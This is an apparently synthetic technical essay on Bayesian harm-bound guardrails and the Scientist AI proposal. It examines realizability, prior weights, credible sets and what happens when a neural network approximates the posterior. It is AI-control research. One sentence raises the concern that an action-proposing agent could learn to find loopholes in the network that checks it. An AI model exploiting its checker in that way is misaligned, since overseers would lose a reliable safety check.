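# Realizability when a neural network defines the hypothesis space

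## The Bayesian bound on harm and the assumptions it needs

Realizability is the assumption that the true hypothesis about how the data arise is among those the learner can consider. For a Bayesian learner, which assigns each hypothesis a probability, the assumption also requires the true hypothesis to have a prior probability above zero. Many standard results on Bayesian learning depend on this assumption, including the result that beliefs converge on the truth as data accumulate.

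The assumption matters to AI safety because some researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, want to use Bayesian reasoning as a safety check. When an AI system proposes an action, a separate component would use many theories of the world, each weighted by how well it accounts for the evidence, to compute an upper limit on the probability that the action does harm. If the limit is too high, the component blocks the action. The limit is valid only if the true theory is among those the component weighs, and it is useful only if that theory started with enough weight. In a small problem, people can list the theories and inspect them. But people want such a check for large problems, where a neural network would have to generate the theories, approximate the beliefs about them, or both. Nobody could then list the theories or read off their probabilities,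 and it is no longer obvious what the assumption means.

### Theories, priors and posteriors

In a simple example, a coin landing heads triggers a harmful event, such as a press closing on a hand. A *theory* here is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations and any harm come about. The *hypothesis class* contains three theories, which give heads a probability of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each theory has a *prior weight*, which is its probability before any data come in. The two biased theories have a prior weight of 0.45 each, and the fair one has 0.10.

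The *likelihood* of a theory is the probability it gives to the data that actually came in. After four tosses with two heads and two tails, the likelihood is 9/256 under either biased theory and 16/256 under the fair one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the likelihood and rescales so that the results sum to one:

$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P_{\tau'}(D)}$$

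Here $\tau$ is a theory, $D$ is the data, and the result is the *posterior*. The probability of the fair-coin theory rises only from 0.10 to about 0.165. After forty tosses with twenty heads, it is 0.97. If the coin is fair, this problem satisfies realizability because the true theory is in the class and has positive prior weight.

How fast the truth pulls ahead depends on how much a rival theory's forecasts differ from it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures that difference:

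$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau^* \parallel \tau) = \sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\,\log\frac{P_{\tau^*}(z)}{P_\tau(z)}$$

The star marks the true theory, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes $z$ of one observation. The divergence is zero when the two theories give the same probabilities. With independent observations, the logarithm of the ratio of the truth's posterior to the rival's grows by exactly this amount per observation, on average. Between a fair coin and either biased one, the divergence is 0.144 in natural logarithms, so forty tosses add about 5.75 to the log ratio on average, which corresponds to a factor of 315 in the odds.

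If the fair coin is taken out of the class and the two biased theories get a weight of one half each, while the real coin stays fair, then no theory in the class is the true one. This is called *misspecification*. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works through essentially this case and shows that the log-odds between the two wrong theories follow an unbiased random walk, so the posterior does not settle at half and half. Each head multiplies the odds by three in favour of the theory biased towards heads, and each tail multiplies them by three in favour of the other. A run of 47 heads and 53 tails is ordinary for a fair coin, and it leaves odds of 729 to 1 in favour of the theory that heads comes up a quarter of the time. The learner would then put the chance of harm on the next toss at about 25 percent, with great confidence, when it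 is 50. More data does not fix this, because the odds later swing back and go on swinging without limit.

### Amortized inference and GFlowNets

The denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over all the theories. It is easy to compute for three theories, but no computer can finish it for a space of computer programs, or of causal diagrams over a few dozen variables. Statisticians have long worked around this with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that sample theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. MCMC is slow, and it has to start again for every new dataset.

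Amortized inference uses computation up front to train a neural network, which then gives each answer in one fast pass (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, 2024). *Posterior SBC* (2025), a paper on checking such tools, divides the procedure into two stages. In training, a computer draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and adjusts the network to map the data back to a distribution over the parameters. In use, the network takes a real dataset and returns an approximate posterior. The simulated data come from the statistician's assumed model, so the network learns the posterior under that model. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, observe that most existing methods target one fixed model or a narrow family and need retraining outside it. Their network also takes a description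 of the prior and the likelihood as input, so it can handle a wider range of models without retraining, but it returns only a Gaussian approximation. The *amortization error* is the gap between a network's output and the exact posterior it was trained to match.

One tool for theories that are structured objects, rather than a handful of numbers, is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. Deleu's doctoral thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), supervised by Bengio, describes it as a network that builds an object piece by piece (a causal diagram arrow by arrow, for instance) and is trained to produce each finished object with a frequency proportional to a given reward. If the reward is prior times likelihood, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would draw diagrams from the exact posterior. That product can be computed for a single diagram even when summing it over all diagrams is infeasible.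 *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) points out that the trained network is reusable and yields many plausible graphs, whereas a point estimate gives only one. Training can go wrong, as discussed later.

### The bound

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) published the best-known version of the harm bound at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The coin example above comes from an appendix to their paper. In the paper, harm is a yes-or-no event $H$, and each theory gives a probability of harm for each context $x$, for example a situation together with a proposed action. A *guardrail* is a check that blocks the action when the estimated probability of harm is too high, which leaves the question of how to choose that estimate.

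The most obvious estimate of an action's risk, the posterior-weighted average of the theories' harm probabilities, can be too low. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a committee whose members hold theories that fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the member who holds it is in a minority, the committee can vote to allow an action that is dangerous according to the correct theory. Following the most pessimistic member removes that risk, because that member's estimate of harm is at least as high as the correct one. But then a single member with a far-fetched theory can veto every action. The committee therefore needs a rule for who counts as plausible that excludes such members without excluding the one who is right. The paper's two main results are two such rules.

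The simpler rule covers data that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every observation comes from the same distribution and none influences another. For a context $x$, pick the theory $\tilde\tau$ that maximizes the posterior times the harm probability. Proposition 3.3 of the paper says that after some finite number of observations, the true probability of harm is never above the harm probability under $\tilde\tau$. The proof is short. With i.i.d. data, a countable class of distinct theories and a positive prior weight on the truth, the posterior converges to the truth, so from some point on the truth has a larger posterior than any rival. From then on, writing $h(\tau)$ for the harm probability under $\tau$,

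$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tau^*)$$

and dividing by the truth's posterior gives the result. The catch is the phrase "from some point on". The proposition does not say how many observations that takes, and a guardrail would have to run before anyone knew whether the point had come.

An AI system that acts in the world also changes the data it gets, so the i.i.d. assumption fails in the cases of most interest. The second result does without it. Theories are now distributions over whole histories of observations, labelled by an index $i$, with $i^*$ for the true one. The argument follows a single quantity, the inverse of the posterior on the truth:

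$$W_t = \frac{1}{P(i^*\mid Z_{1:t})}$$

where $Z_{1:t}$ is everything observed up to time $t$. Large values of $W_t$ are bad news, since they mean that the evidence has turned against the true theory. When a new observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies $W_t$ by $m(z)/P_{\tau^*}(z)$, where $m(z)$ is the posterior-weighted average of all the theories' forecasts for $z$. The observation itself comes from the true theory. So the expected multiplier is

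$$\sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{P_{\tau^*}(z)} \;\le\; \sum_z m(z) = 1$$

$W_t$ therefore does not rise on average, which makes it a supermartingale. Unlucky data can count against the true hypothesis for a while, but the data do not tend to do so.

Ville's inequality, a classical result, extends this to all future times. It states that a non-negative supermartingale starting at $W_0$ ever reaches a level $\lambda$ with probability at most $W_0/\lambda$. In the paper's analogy, a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding has at most a one in twenty chance of ever multiplying its price by twenty, because otherwise buying and waiting would make money on average. Here $W_0$ is $1/P(i^*)$, so setting $\lambda$ to $1/(\delta P(i^*))$ gives Proposition 4.2, which states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior on the truth never falls below $\delta$ times its prior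 weight. The fair coin in the first example has a prior weight of 0.10, so for $\delta = 0.05$ the floor is 0.005.

Bengio and colleagues also show that no higher floor holds in general. Suppose there are two theories. The true theory gives the first observation a probability $\delta$ of being a 1, the other gives it a probability of 1, and the two agree on all later observations. With probability $\delta$, the first observation is a 1. If the true theory had a small prior weight, its posterior then drops to about $\delta$ times that weight and stays there, because later observations can't distinguish the theories.

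It remains to say which theories count as plausible. Rank them by posterior, highest first, and choose a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A theory is in the credible set if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it:

$$I^{\alpha}_{t} = \Big\{\, i^{n} : P(i^{n}\mid Z_{1:t}) \ge \alpha \sum_{m\le n} P(i^{m}\mid Z_{1:t}) \Big\}$$

For any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1 the set is finite, even when the class is not. The combined posterior never exceeds one, so any theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ is in. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, the floor guarantees that the truth qualifies. That gives the main result, Proposition 4.5. Write $h_t(i)$ for the probability of harm at time $t$ under theory $i$, given the history so far and the context. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all times and all contexts at once,

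$$h_t(i^*)\;\le\;\max_{i\in I^{\alpha}_{t}} h_t(i)$$

In words: ask every credible theory how likely harm is, and take the worst answer.

In the coin example, the condition requires $\alpha$ below 0.005, so we set it to 0.004. After forty tosses with twenty heads, the theory that heads comes up three times in four still has a posterior of 0.014. That keeps it in the set, so the limit on harm for the next toss is 0.75. After sixty tosses with thirty heads, its posterior is about 0.0008, so it drops out and the limit falls to 0.5, the true value.

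The construction comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which shares one author, Michael Cohen, with this paper and defines the same kind of set over models of a human demonstrator. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any credible model gives it, and hands control back to the human with the remaining probability. In a toy problem with about half a million models and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help in roughly 487 of 32,768 steps, averaged over twenty runs, and none of the imaginary clients it served left. As a rule of thumb, the 2021 paper recommends setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true model, which the programmers will have to estimate because they presumably do not know the true model.

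### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated bandit, a row of slot-machine arms with unknown rewards. It had ten arms, each described by ten binary features visible to the agent. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted towards the reward, and an arm's reward was the number of those features it had, plus random noise. A reward above a set threshold made the bandit explode and ended the episode, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety by design. An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and it also ended if a guardrail rejected all ten arms. The agent started with a uniform prior over the 1,024 possible hidden vectors, updated it exactly after every reward, and favoured arms with high expected rewards.

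The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes for each setting: one for each of the two propositions, one that used the plain posterior average, and one that used the true theory, which would be unknown in practice. Each rejected an arm when its estimate of the explosion probability passed a cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.1, even the guardrail that used the true theory let many episodes end in explosions, because a 10 percent risk taken 25 times gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion. The Proposition 4.5 guardrail depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near one, it rejected few arms and explosions were common. With $\alpha$ near zero, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions but little reward. At intermediate values it performed much like the plain average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

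The guardrail is extremely cautious at low $\alpha$ because it initially evaluates every arm using the theory that gives that arm the highest chance of exploding. Under a uniform prior over 1,024 vectors, any $\alpha$ up to 1/1,024 puts every vector in the credible set before the first pull. The set therefore includes the vector in which all ten features yield reward, and no other vector gives any arm a higher chance of exploding.

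A further test measured how often the bound exceeded the true harm probability for an agent that picked arms at random. The bound held more often than the theory guarantees, by a wide margin at large $\alpha$. But for actions with a true harm probability of one half, the bound was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large. The good overall record came from the less dangerous actions, so judging such a guardrail by its average record would miss its failures on the more dangerous ones, which matter most.

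The hidden vector in every episode was drawn from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, the form of the noise was known, and the posterior was exact, so realizability held by construction. The experiment is good evidence of how cautious the rule is when its assumptions are true, but it was not meant to test how the rule behaves when they are false and provides no evidence about that.

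### Realizability is not enough

In the bandit example, each vector has a prior weight of 1/1,024. For the bound to hold with 95 percent probability, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the condition requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. A theory therefore remains under consideration until its posterior has fallen to about 1 in 20,000.

The paper also gives a weaker bound, Proposition 4.3, which needs no credible set. It takes the largest product of posterior and harm probability over all theories and divides it by $\delta P(i^*)$. In the bandit example, which has only ten unknown bits, this multiplies the largest product by 20,480. To certify a harm probability under one percent, that product would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁷. If it is above 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, the bound exceeds one and carries no information.

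Two different things can go wrong. Realizability fails if the true theory is missing from the class or has zero prior weight. Even if the true theory has positive weight, that weight may be so small that the bound is useless. Here, *prior adequacy* means that the true theory has enough prior weight for the bound to be useful. It is a matter of degree and depends on how much caution the people running the system can tolerate.

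The designs under discussion use priors that depend on a theory's length, rather than uniform priors over small sets. In the February 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests representing theories as computer programs, with a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$ for a program that takes $L$ bits to write down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out his "Scientist AI" proposal at length, also uses a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory. Such a prior is attractive because it favors simple theories and gives every theory that can be written down a nonzero probability. The table assumes a weight of exactly $2^{-L}$ and keeps $\delta$ at 0.05.

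| Length of the true theory | Prior weight | $\alpha$ must be below | Factor in the weaker bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits (the bandit) | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,480 |
| 20 bits | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
| 100 bits | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 3.9 × 10⁻³² | 2.5 × 10³¹ |
| 1,000 bits | 9.3 × 10⁻³⁰² | 4.7 × 10⁻³⁰³ | 2.1 × 10³⁰² |

A thousand bits is 125 characters of ordinary text, and a theory of anything an AI system might do in the world would surely be longer. Realizability holds equally in all four rows.

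With i.i.d. data, more observations can mostly make up for a small prior weight. If the true theory is a fair coin and starts 1,000 bits (693 nats) behind a biased rival, gaining 0.144 nats per toss would let it catch up in about 4,800 tosses on average. Catching up would take longer if the rival's forecasts were more similar. Without the i.i.d. assumption, the guarantee does not ensure this recovery, because the observations that could raise the true theory's weight may never come, as in the two-theory example above. The designer therefore has to allow for the small weight in advance through $\alpha$, which leads to more rejected actions.

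Suppose a designer fixes $\alpha$ at one in a million and wants 95 percent confidence. The guarantee then covers the true theory only if that theory's prior weight is above 2 × 10⁻⁵. Prior weights sum to one, so fewer than 50,000 theories can have that much, even if the class contains infinitely many theories and each has positive weight.

### When a network replaces the list

So far we have assumed that someone can write the theories down. Bengio and colleagues do not expect this to be possible in practice. They list the tractability of the posterior among the open problems at the end of their paper, and they propose to address it with amortized inference, which means training a network to estimate the posterior. Using a network changes three things.

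The most obvious problem is that nobody can enumerate the theories any more. Finding the credible set requires ranking theories by posterior probability, and computing the bound requires taking a maximum over that set. A network that generates theories can supply samples, but the worst theory among the samples need not be the worst in the set. According to the paper, approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. The proofs also need a countable class, in which a single theory can have positive probability. If the theories are settings of a network's weights, treated as real numbers with a smooth prior, then each setting has a prior probability of zero, and the condition on $\alpha$ cannot hold for any positive $\alpha$.

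The prior weight of the truth is also hard to determine when the prior exists only in the behaviour of a trained network. In the bandit, anyone can state this weight without knowing the hidden vector, because all the vectors have the same weight. With a prior of $2^{-L}$, a designer who assumes that the true theory takes at most $n$ bits can conclude that its weight is at least $2^{-n}$. Neither argument works for the trained network. The advice of Cohen and colleagues to estimate the weight still applies, but it is hard to say what the estimate would be based on. An overestimate is dangerous because it would be easy to miss, since the guardrail would keep producing numbers that look like bounds.

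The supermartingale argument also needs the exact posterior, because it relies on Bayes' rule multiplying the posterior on the true theory by an exact ratio at every step. A network's output follows that rule only as closely as training has made it, so the lower bound on the true theory's posterior does not carry over to an approximation. Even in the bandit, the guarantee depends on posteriors of around one in twenty thousand, and a network could be accurate by any ordinary measure and still round such a posterior down to zero. The paper lists approximation error as a separate open problem, and adds the concern that an agent that proposes actions might learn to find loopholes in the network that checks them.

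The researchers involved already know this. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a forum post introducing the paper, one of its authors expected most readers to object that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and agreed with them. In his August 2024 summary, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio says that the results assume "a sufficiently broad prior" and that the experiments used toy settings where exact calculation is possible. His case for optimism is that a larger network with more training can get closer to the exact posterior without any new data, so the approximation should improve as computing power grows, whereas in most accounts of AI risk more computing power makes matters worse.

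That argument is reasonable, but it covers only the error between the network and the exact posterior. In a later paper from the same programme, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state their safety guarantee relative to the Bayesian posterior, not the true process behind the data. They acknowledge that this posterior can be mistaken because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. In the coin example, a network with unlimited computing power would reproduce the exact posterior over two biased coins, but that posterior would still be wrong because the coin is fair.

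## Realizability as a property of the language in which theories are written

An obvious remedy for misspecification is to make the class so large that it is very likely to contain the truth. Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI, do this. Their class contains every causal model that anyone could write in natural language, mathematics or computer code, at any length. The neural network only approximates the posterior over these theories and doesn't affect which ones belong to the class. Realizability therefore depends on what the language can express, which people can reason about without knowing anything about the network's weights.

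### The Scientist AI design

The Scientist AI is meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. The 2025 design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* consists of two neural networks. A *world model* generates theories that might explain the data, ideally in proportion to their posterior probabilities. An *inference machine* takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. The inference machine can learn largely from synthetic data that the world model generates.

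The design makes this split because stating how a world works often takes far less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, while strong play takes a large network. A short theory can have a substantial prior probability even when its consequences are very hard to compute. Most earlier work that combined deep learning with Bayesian statistics put a probability distribution over a network's weights. In this design, the network instead outputs theories as strings of symbols. There are only countably many strings, so each can have a positive prior probability.

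By 2026 the design had changed. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues describe a *Predictor*, a network that returns the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might assign a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Before training, a step called *contextualization* marks each data item as either a direct observation or a statement by a named source. If someone claims that the Earth is flat, the data records only that they made the claim. Whether the claim is true becomes a *latent* variable, meaning one that nobody observes directly. A trained generator called the *Explainer* proposes latent statements that may be relevant to a question, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities.

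This version has no collection of theories separate from the Predictor. LawZero describes the Predictor as a queryable network of theories, and *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes causal knowledge as implicit in the Predictor until the Explainer extracts the relevant parts. The hypothesis class exists only in the mathematics that defines what the Predictor is supposed to approximate.

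### Requirement 3.11

That mathematics starts from statements, each of which is a yes-or-no variable. "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'" is a statement, but "Hello!" alone is not. A *causal model* $W$ gives every statement a finite set of direct causes, a finite set of random bits, and a function that computes its truth value from them. Since there are infinitely many statements, $W$ is a program that takes a statement and returns its function, rather than a table of functions. $W$ is also a yes-or-no variable, which equals 1 only if all the equations that the program produces hold.

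Each point in the probability space is a complete possible world, with a truth value for every statement, a value for every random bit, a 0 or 1 for every causal model, and a record of which statements entered the dataset. The only restriction is that the equations of a causal model $W$ hold wherever $W = 1$. An unknown distribution $P^*$ over this space represents the truth. The learner starts from a prior $P_0$, which must give every causal model a positive probability, and obtains the posterior by conditioning on the dataset. Unlike the coin theories, causal models need not be mutually exclusive. Two of them can both equal 1, for instance when two programs compute the same thing in different ways.

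A causal model is *correct* if conditioning the prior on it yields the true distribution:

$$P_0(\cdot \mid W) = P^*(\cdot)$$

Requirement 3.11 is that at least one correct model exists. Realizability is this requirement together with the positive prior on every model. For example, if the world were one toss of a fair coin, a program that reads one random bit and reports heads when the bit is 1 would be a correct model.

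Bengio and colleagues defend the requirement in a short remark. The language includes code of unrestricted length, and according to the Church–Turing thesis, a computer program can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. So any theory precise enough to calculate predictions from can be written as a program. They conclude that the class contains every known scientific model.

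This is a strong argument because nobody has to guess what form the truth takes. A statistician who fits a family of curves, by contrast, has to hope that the family includes the true curve. The class even includes programs that no existing computer could run, so the learner's limited computing power doesn't restrict which theories the class contains.

### What the language leaves out

The Church–Turing thesis is about calculation by rule. Whether every process in nature is computable is a separate question about physics. There are countably many programs and uncountably many real numbers, so if some physical constant were an arbitrary real number, almost certainly no program would produce it exactly.

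The definitions in the 2026 paper are stricter than that. Each function uses finitely many fair random bits, so once the causes are fixed, the probability it gives a statement is always a whole number divided by a power of two. If a die shows a five or a six with a probability of exactly one third, no causal model is correct. With twenty random bits, a model can come within about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of one third. It would take about four trillion rolls, on average, for the data to shift the odds against that model by a factor of 2.7, so the error doesn't matter for any practical forecast.

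It still does not satisfy the requirement, and the theorems use the requirement as written. In the paper on the harm bound, Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result for independent data can be adapted when the truth is missing by replacing it with the theories that have the smallest KL divergence from it. For the die, no theory has the smallest divergence, because one more random bit always brings a model closer. The argument from expressive power therefore supports the claim that some model comes arbitrarily close to the truth better than it supports Requirement 3.11 itself.

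Data collection causes a more practical problem. A causal model has equations for the statements but none for the variables that record which statements entered the dataset, so the prior must supply the distribution of those variables. Yet a correct model must match $P^*$ on the whole space, including those variables. If a hospital files a report only when a treatment goes wrong, and the prior treats filing as unrelated to the outcome, then no causal model is correct, however expressive the language is.

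Bengio and colleagues also require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, so that past data can inform forecasts. The laws of physics plausibly satisfy this. A statement about the first use of a new technology satisfies it only if the model describes that event as an instance of an older kind of event.

### How much weight the true theory gets

Requirement 3.11 does not ensure prior adequacy. The remark defending it also specifies a prior that falls exponentially with length. Under such a prior, a true theory of 1,000 bits needs an $\alpha$ below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³, as calculated earlier.

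A threshold that low keeps the true theory in the credible set, but it also keeps many others. One example is the true theory with an added exception, that the next new kind of action causes a disaster. If the data contain nothing like that action, both theories fit equally well, and only the amended theory's extra length lowers its posterior relative to the true one. If the exception takes $e$ bits to state, the amended theory has $2^{-e}$ times the posterior of the true theory. Since 5 × 10⁻³⁰³ is about $2^{-1004}$, the amended theory stays in the credible set as long as the exception takes no more than roughly 1,000 bits, which is enough for a sentence of English. The amended theory predicts certain harm from the new action, so the bound is one. The guardrail would therefore block every new kind of action, however much data there was about other things.

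Raising $\alpha$ removes these theories, but also removes a true theory of the same form. Suppose a machine fails in extreme cold, the data contain no cold days, and stating the exception takes 30 bits. The true theory then has about a billionth of the posterior probability of the simpler theory that the machine is safe. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, the credible set excludes the true theory, and we could not tell this from the data.

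*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the same arithmetic to argue for safety. If encoding a hidden harmful agenda took ten extra bits, a theory's prior weight would fall by a factor of 1,024, so such theories should do badly. The calculation is right, but a theory that needs ten extra bits to describe a real hazard gets the same penalty.

The best reply is that the true theory may be short compared with the data. Bengio and his coauthors argue that the system needs only about as much real-world data as it takes to identify the leading theories, and that the equations of physics can be written in very few bits. But a correct model under Requirement 3.11 has to give the right probabilities for every statement in the language, including statements about people, companies and software. The equations of physics cannot do that without a translation from particles to such statements,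 and nobody knows how long that translation would be. In the cold-weather case, extra data also help only if some of them are relevant to what happens in the cold.

The 2026 design does not need such a tiny $\alpha$, because its guardrail does not use a credible set. The guardrail compares the Predictor's estimates of the probability of harm with and without releasing an answer, so Bengio and colleagues measure safety against the posterior. But a posterior estimate is an average over theories, and in the cold-weather case the true theory would have about a billionth of the weight in that average.

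### The choice of language

A theory has a length only relative to a language. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the choice of language as an important question and leaves it open. A standard result in the theory of description length limits how much the choice can matter. Suppose someone can write an interpreter for language B in language A, and the interpreter takes $c$ bits. Any theory that takes $L$ bits in B then takes at most $L + c$ bits in A, since the interpreter followed by the theory is itself a valid description. In terms of prior weight:

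$$2^{-L_A(\tau)} \;\ge\; 2^{-c}\; 2^{-L_B(\tau)}$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every theory, so a theory with positive weight in one general-purpose language has positive weight in any other. Realizability therefore does not depend on which of these languages is chosen, but prior adequacy does. With an interpreter of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, changing the language could reduce a theory's weight by a factor of up to about 10²⁴⁰⁸, though many theories would have similar lengths in both languages. For any given theory, someone could design a language in which it takes one bit and another in which it takes a million. Bengio and colleagues intend their prior to be broad and "epistemically neutral", but a prior based on description length is neutral only relative to its language.

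Natural language is a sensible choice insofar as it has short words for things people have found important, including most familiar kinds of harm. A hazard that nobody has had reason to name takes longer to describe.

Natural language also makes the network matter again. In the mathematics, causal models are programs, and natural language only names their variables. The definitions take the meanings of those names as given, but in a working system the Predictor has to learn them. If the meaning it learns for a statement about harm differs from what the writers meant, it may assign accurate probabilities to the wrong event.

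Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume the intended reading and argue for it informally. The same words name a latent fact and the content of many claims about it, and the fact has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions across many contexts. A deviant reading should explain all this less compactly than the intended one. They propose to test the assumption with pairs of statements that differ only in whether they report a fact or a claim, and by checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. These tests are sensible, but they apply to a particular trained network, and the expressive power of the language cannot determine whether the assumption holds.

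### A world that contains the predictor

A complete theory of the world has to cover the system that is learning about it, because the system's predictions affect what people do. This looks circular, since a prediction about the effects of a prediction could itself have effects. Bengio and colleagues handle this by building the set of statements in levels. The first level contains ordinary statements. Each further level adds a statement for every binary digit of every prediction that the system could release about the level below. Together, the levels cover predictions about predictions to any depth, and the set remains countable.

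The Predictor then treats a released prediction as an intervention, meaning a value set from outside. It estimates what would happen if the system released the value $q$, without taking $q$ as evidence about the past. A model therefore has to describe how people would react to a forecast of, say, 0.3, but it does not have to simulate the network that produced the forecast.

Suppose a trader can move a price alone, buys when the released probability of a rise is below one half, and sells otherwise. A very short causal model expresses this world: the price rises if $q < 1/2$. No forecast is accurate, however, because any value below one half makes a rise certain and any other value rules it out. The consistency condition in the 2026 paper, which requires the released value to remain the Predictor's forecast after its own effects,

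$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

has no solution here. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues let the code around the Predictor release a value that comes as near as possible to satisfying the condition, and that code can also withhold an answer. The failure lies in what the system can truthfully publish. The world itself is still in the class.

The answer is incomplete because the statements include the released predictions, so a correct model must also give the right probabilities for what the system will release. A program could do this by including a description of the trained network and the code around it, which might add billions of bits to its length. Treating predictions as interventions helps with questions about their consequences, but correctness still requires the right probabilities for the predictions themselves.

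The formal language also does not yet include questions about interventions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and sketch a way to include them, but leave the details for later work. Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to such questions in practice as an open problem.

### Whether the Explainer shrinks the class

The class may contain every program, but the Explainer proposes only a few latent statements for each question, so one might suspect that the class is in practice limited to what the Explainer can propose. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer is a computational device and "not an independent source of truth". The prior and the data alone define the posterior.

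A small calculation supports them. Suppose the question is whether a pressure vessel will burst, and the Explainer proposes the statement that a valve is stuck. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.02. It puts the chance of a burst at 0.9 if the valve is stuck and 0.001 if it is not. The total is

$$0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.019$$

If the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another, it will also give 0.019 when nobody mentions the valve. So a statement left out of an explanation can still have a nonzero probability, unlike a theory left out of a list.

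A network's direct answers are not reliably consistent, which is one reason to have an Explainer. If the direct answer would be 0.001, failing to propose the valve makes the risk look nineteen times smaller than it is. Proposing it may not be enough, because the system samples truth values and averages the results. If it draws ten samples, there is an 82 percent chance that the valve is stuck in none of them, and the estimate is again 0.001. More samples would fix this, but the number needed grows as the hazard gets rarer.

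Omissions matter more during training. The Predictor learns about unobserved facts partly through the statements that the Explainer proposes, so it gets less training on hazards that those statements leave out. When a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true. This requirement covers many hazards that people have written about, but not those that nobody has described. Bengio and colleagues assume that training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the questions it will face. The suspicion about the class is thus mistaken by definition, but the approximation is likely to be worst for unfamiliar hazards, where a guardrail's accuracy matters most.

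### Partial theories

Requirement 3.11 calls for a single model that is correct about everything, which no scientist has ever had. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests a less demanding approach, in which each theory refers only to some aspects of the world. The world model would generate pieces of a causal model, each with a few relevant statements and the causal links between them. Human science works similarly, with separate theories for molecules, cells and economies.

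Partial theories ease the problem of prior weight. A piece that takes 50 bits to state has a weight of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ under the length prior, far larger than the weight of a 1,000-bit theory. More generally, a piece's prior probability is the sum of the weights of the many complete theories compatible with it, so it can be quite probable even if each of those theories has a negligible weight.

But a theory of only some aspects of the world does not by itself give a probability for the data, because the data also depend on other things. The inference machine has to estimate that probability by averaging over everything the theory does not specify. Bengio and his coauthors point out that these estimates will tend to be too low for theories whose consequences are hard to compute. For instance, quantum physics applies to large molecules, but the network could not compute its predictions for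 them, so the approximate posterior would favor chemistry. They regard this as a reasonable way to choose theories suited to a domain. It also means that a true theory of some hazard can receive a lower approximate posterior probability than a false one because its consequences are harder to compute, even though it is in the hypothesis class and fits the data better.

The harm bound does not carry over to partial theories either. Let $F$ be the set of complete theories that contain a given true piece, and let $P_F(z)$ be their average forecast for the next observation, weighted by their posteriors. With $m(z)$ again the average forecast of all the theories, the inverse of the posterior on $F$ has an expected multiplier of

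$$\sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{P_F(z)}$$

Unlike the forecast of the complete true theory, $P_F$ need not match the truth, so the sum can exceed one. The posterior on a true piece can then tend to fall as data come in. This can happen when one observation depends on several pieces. For example, a true theory of a valve can lose probability because the available theories of the sensor that monitors it are wrong. It does not happen if the pieces are independent in the prior and each bears on separate data, because then errors in the other pieces affect $m$ and $P_F$ equally.

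In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat overlapping theories such as physics and chemistry as parts of a single causal model, and Requirement 3.11 applies to the whole model. They expect to need a different formalism that handles abstraction better, but leave it outside the paper's scope. For now, partial theories are a proposal about what the network should generate, while the formal assumption still requires a complete model.

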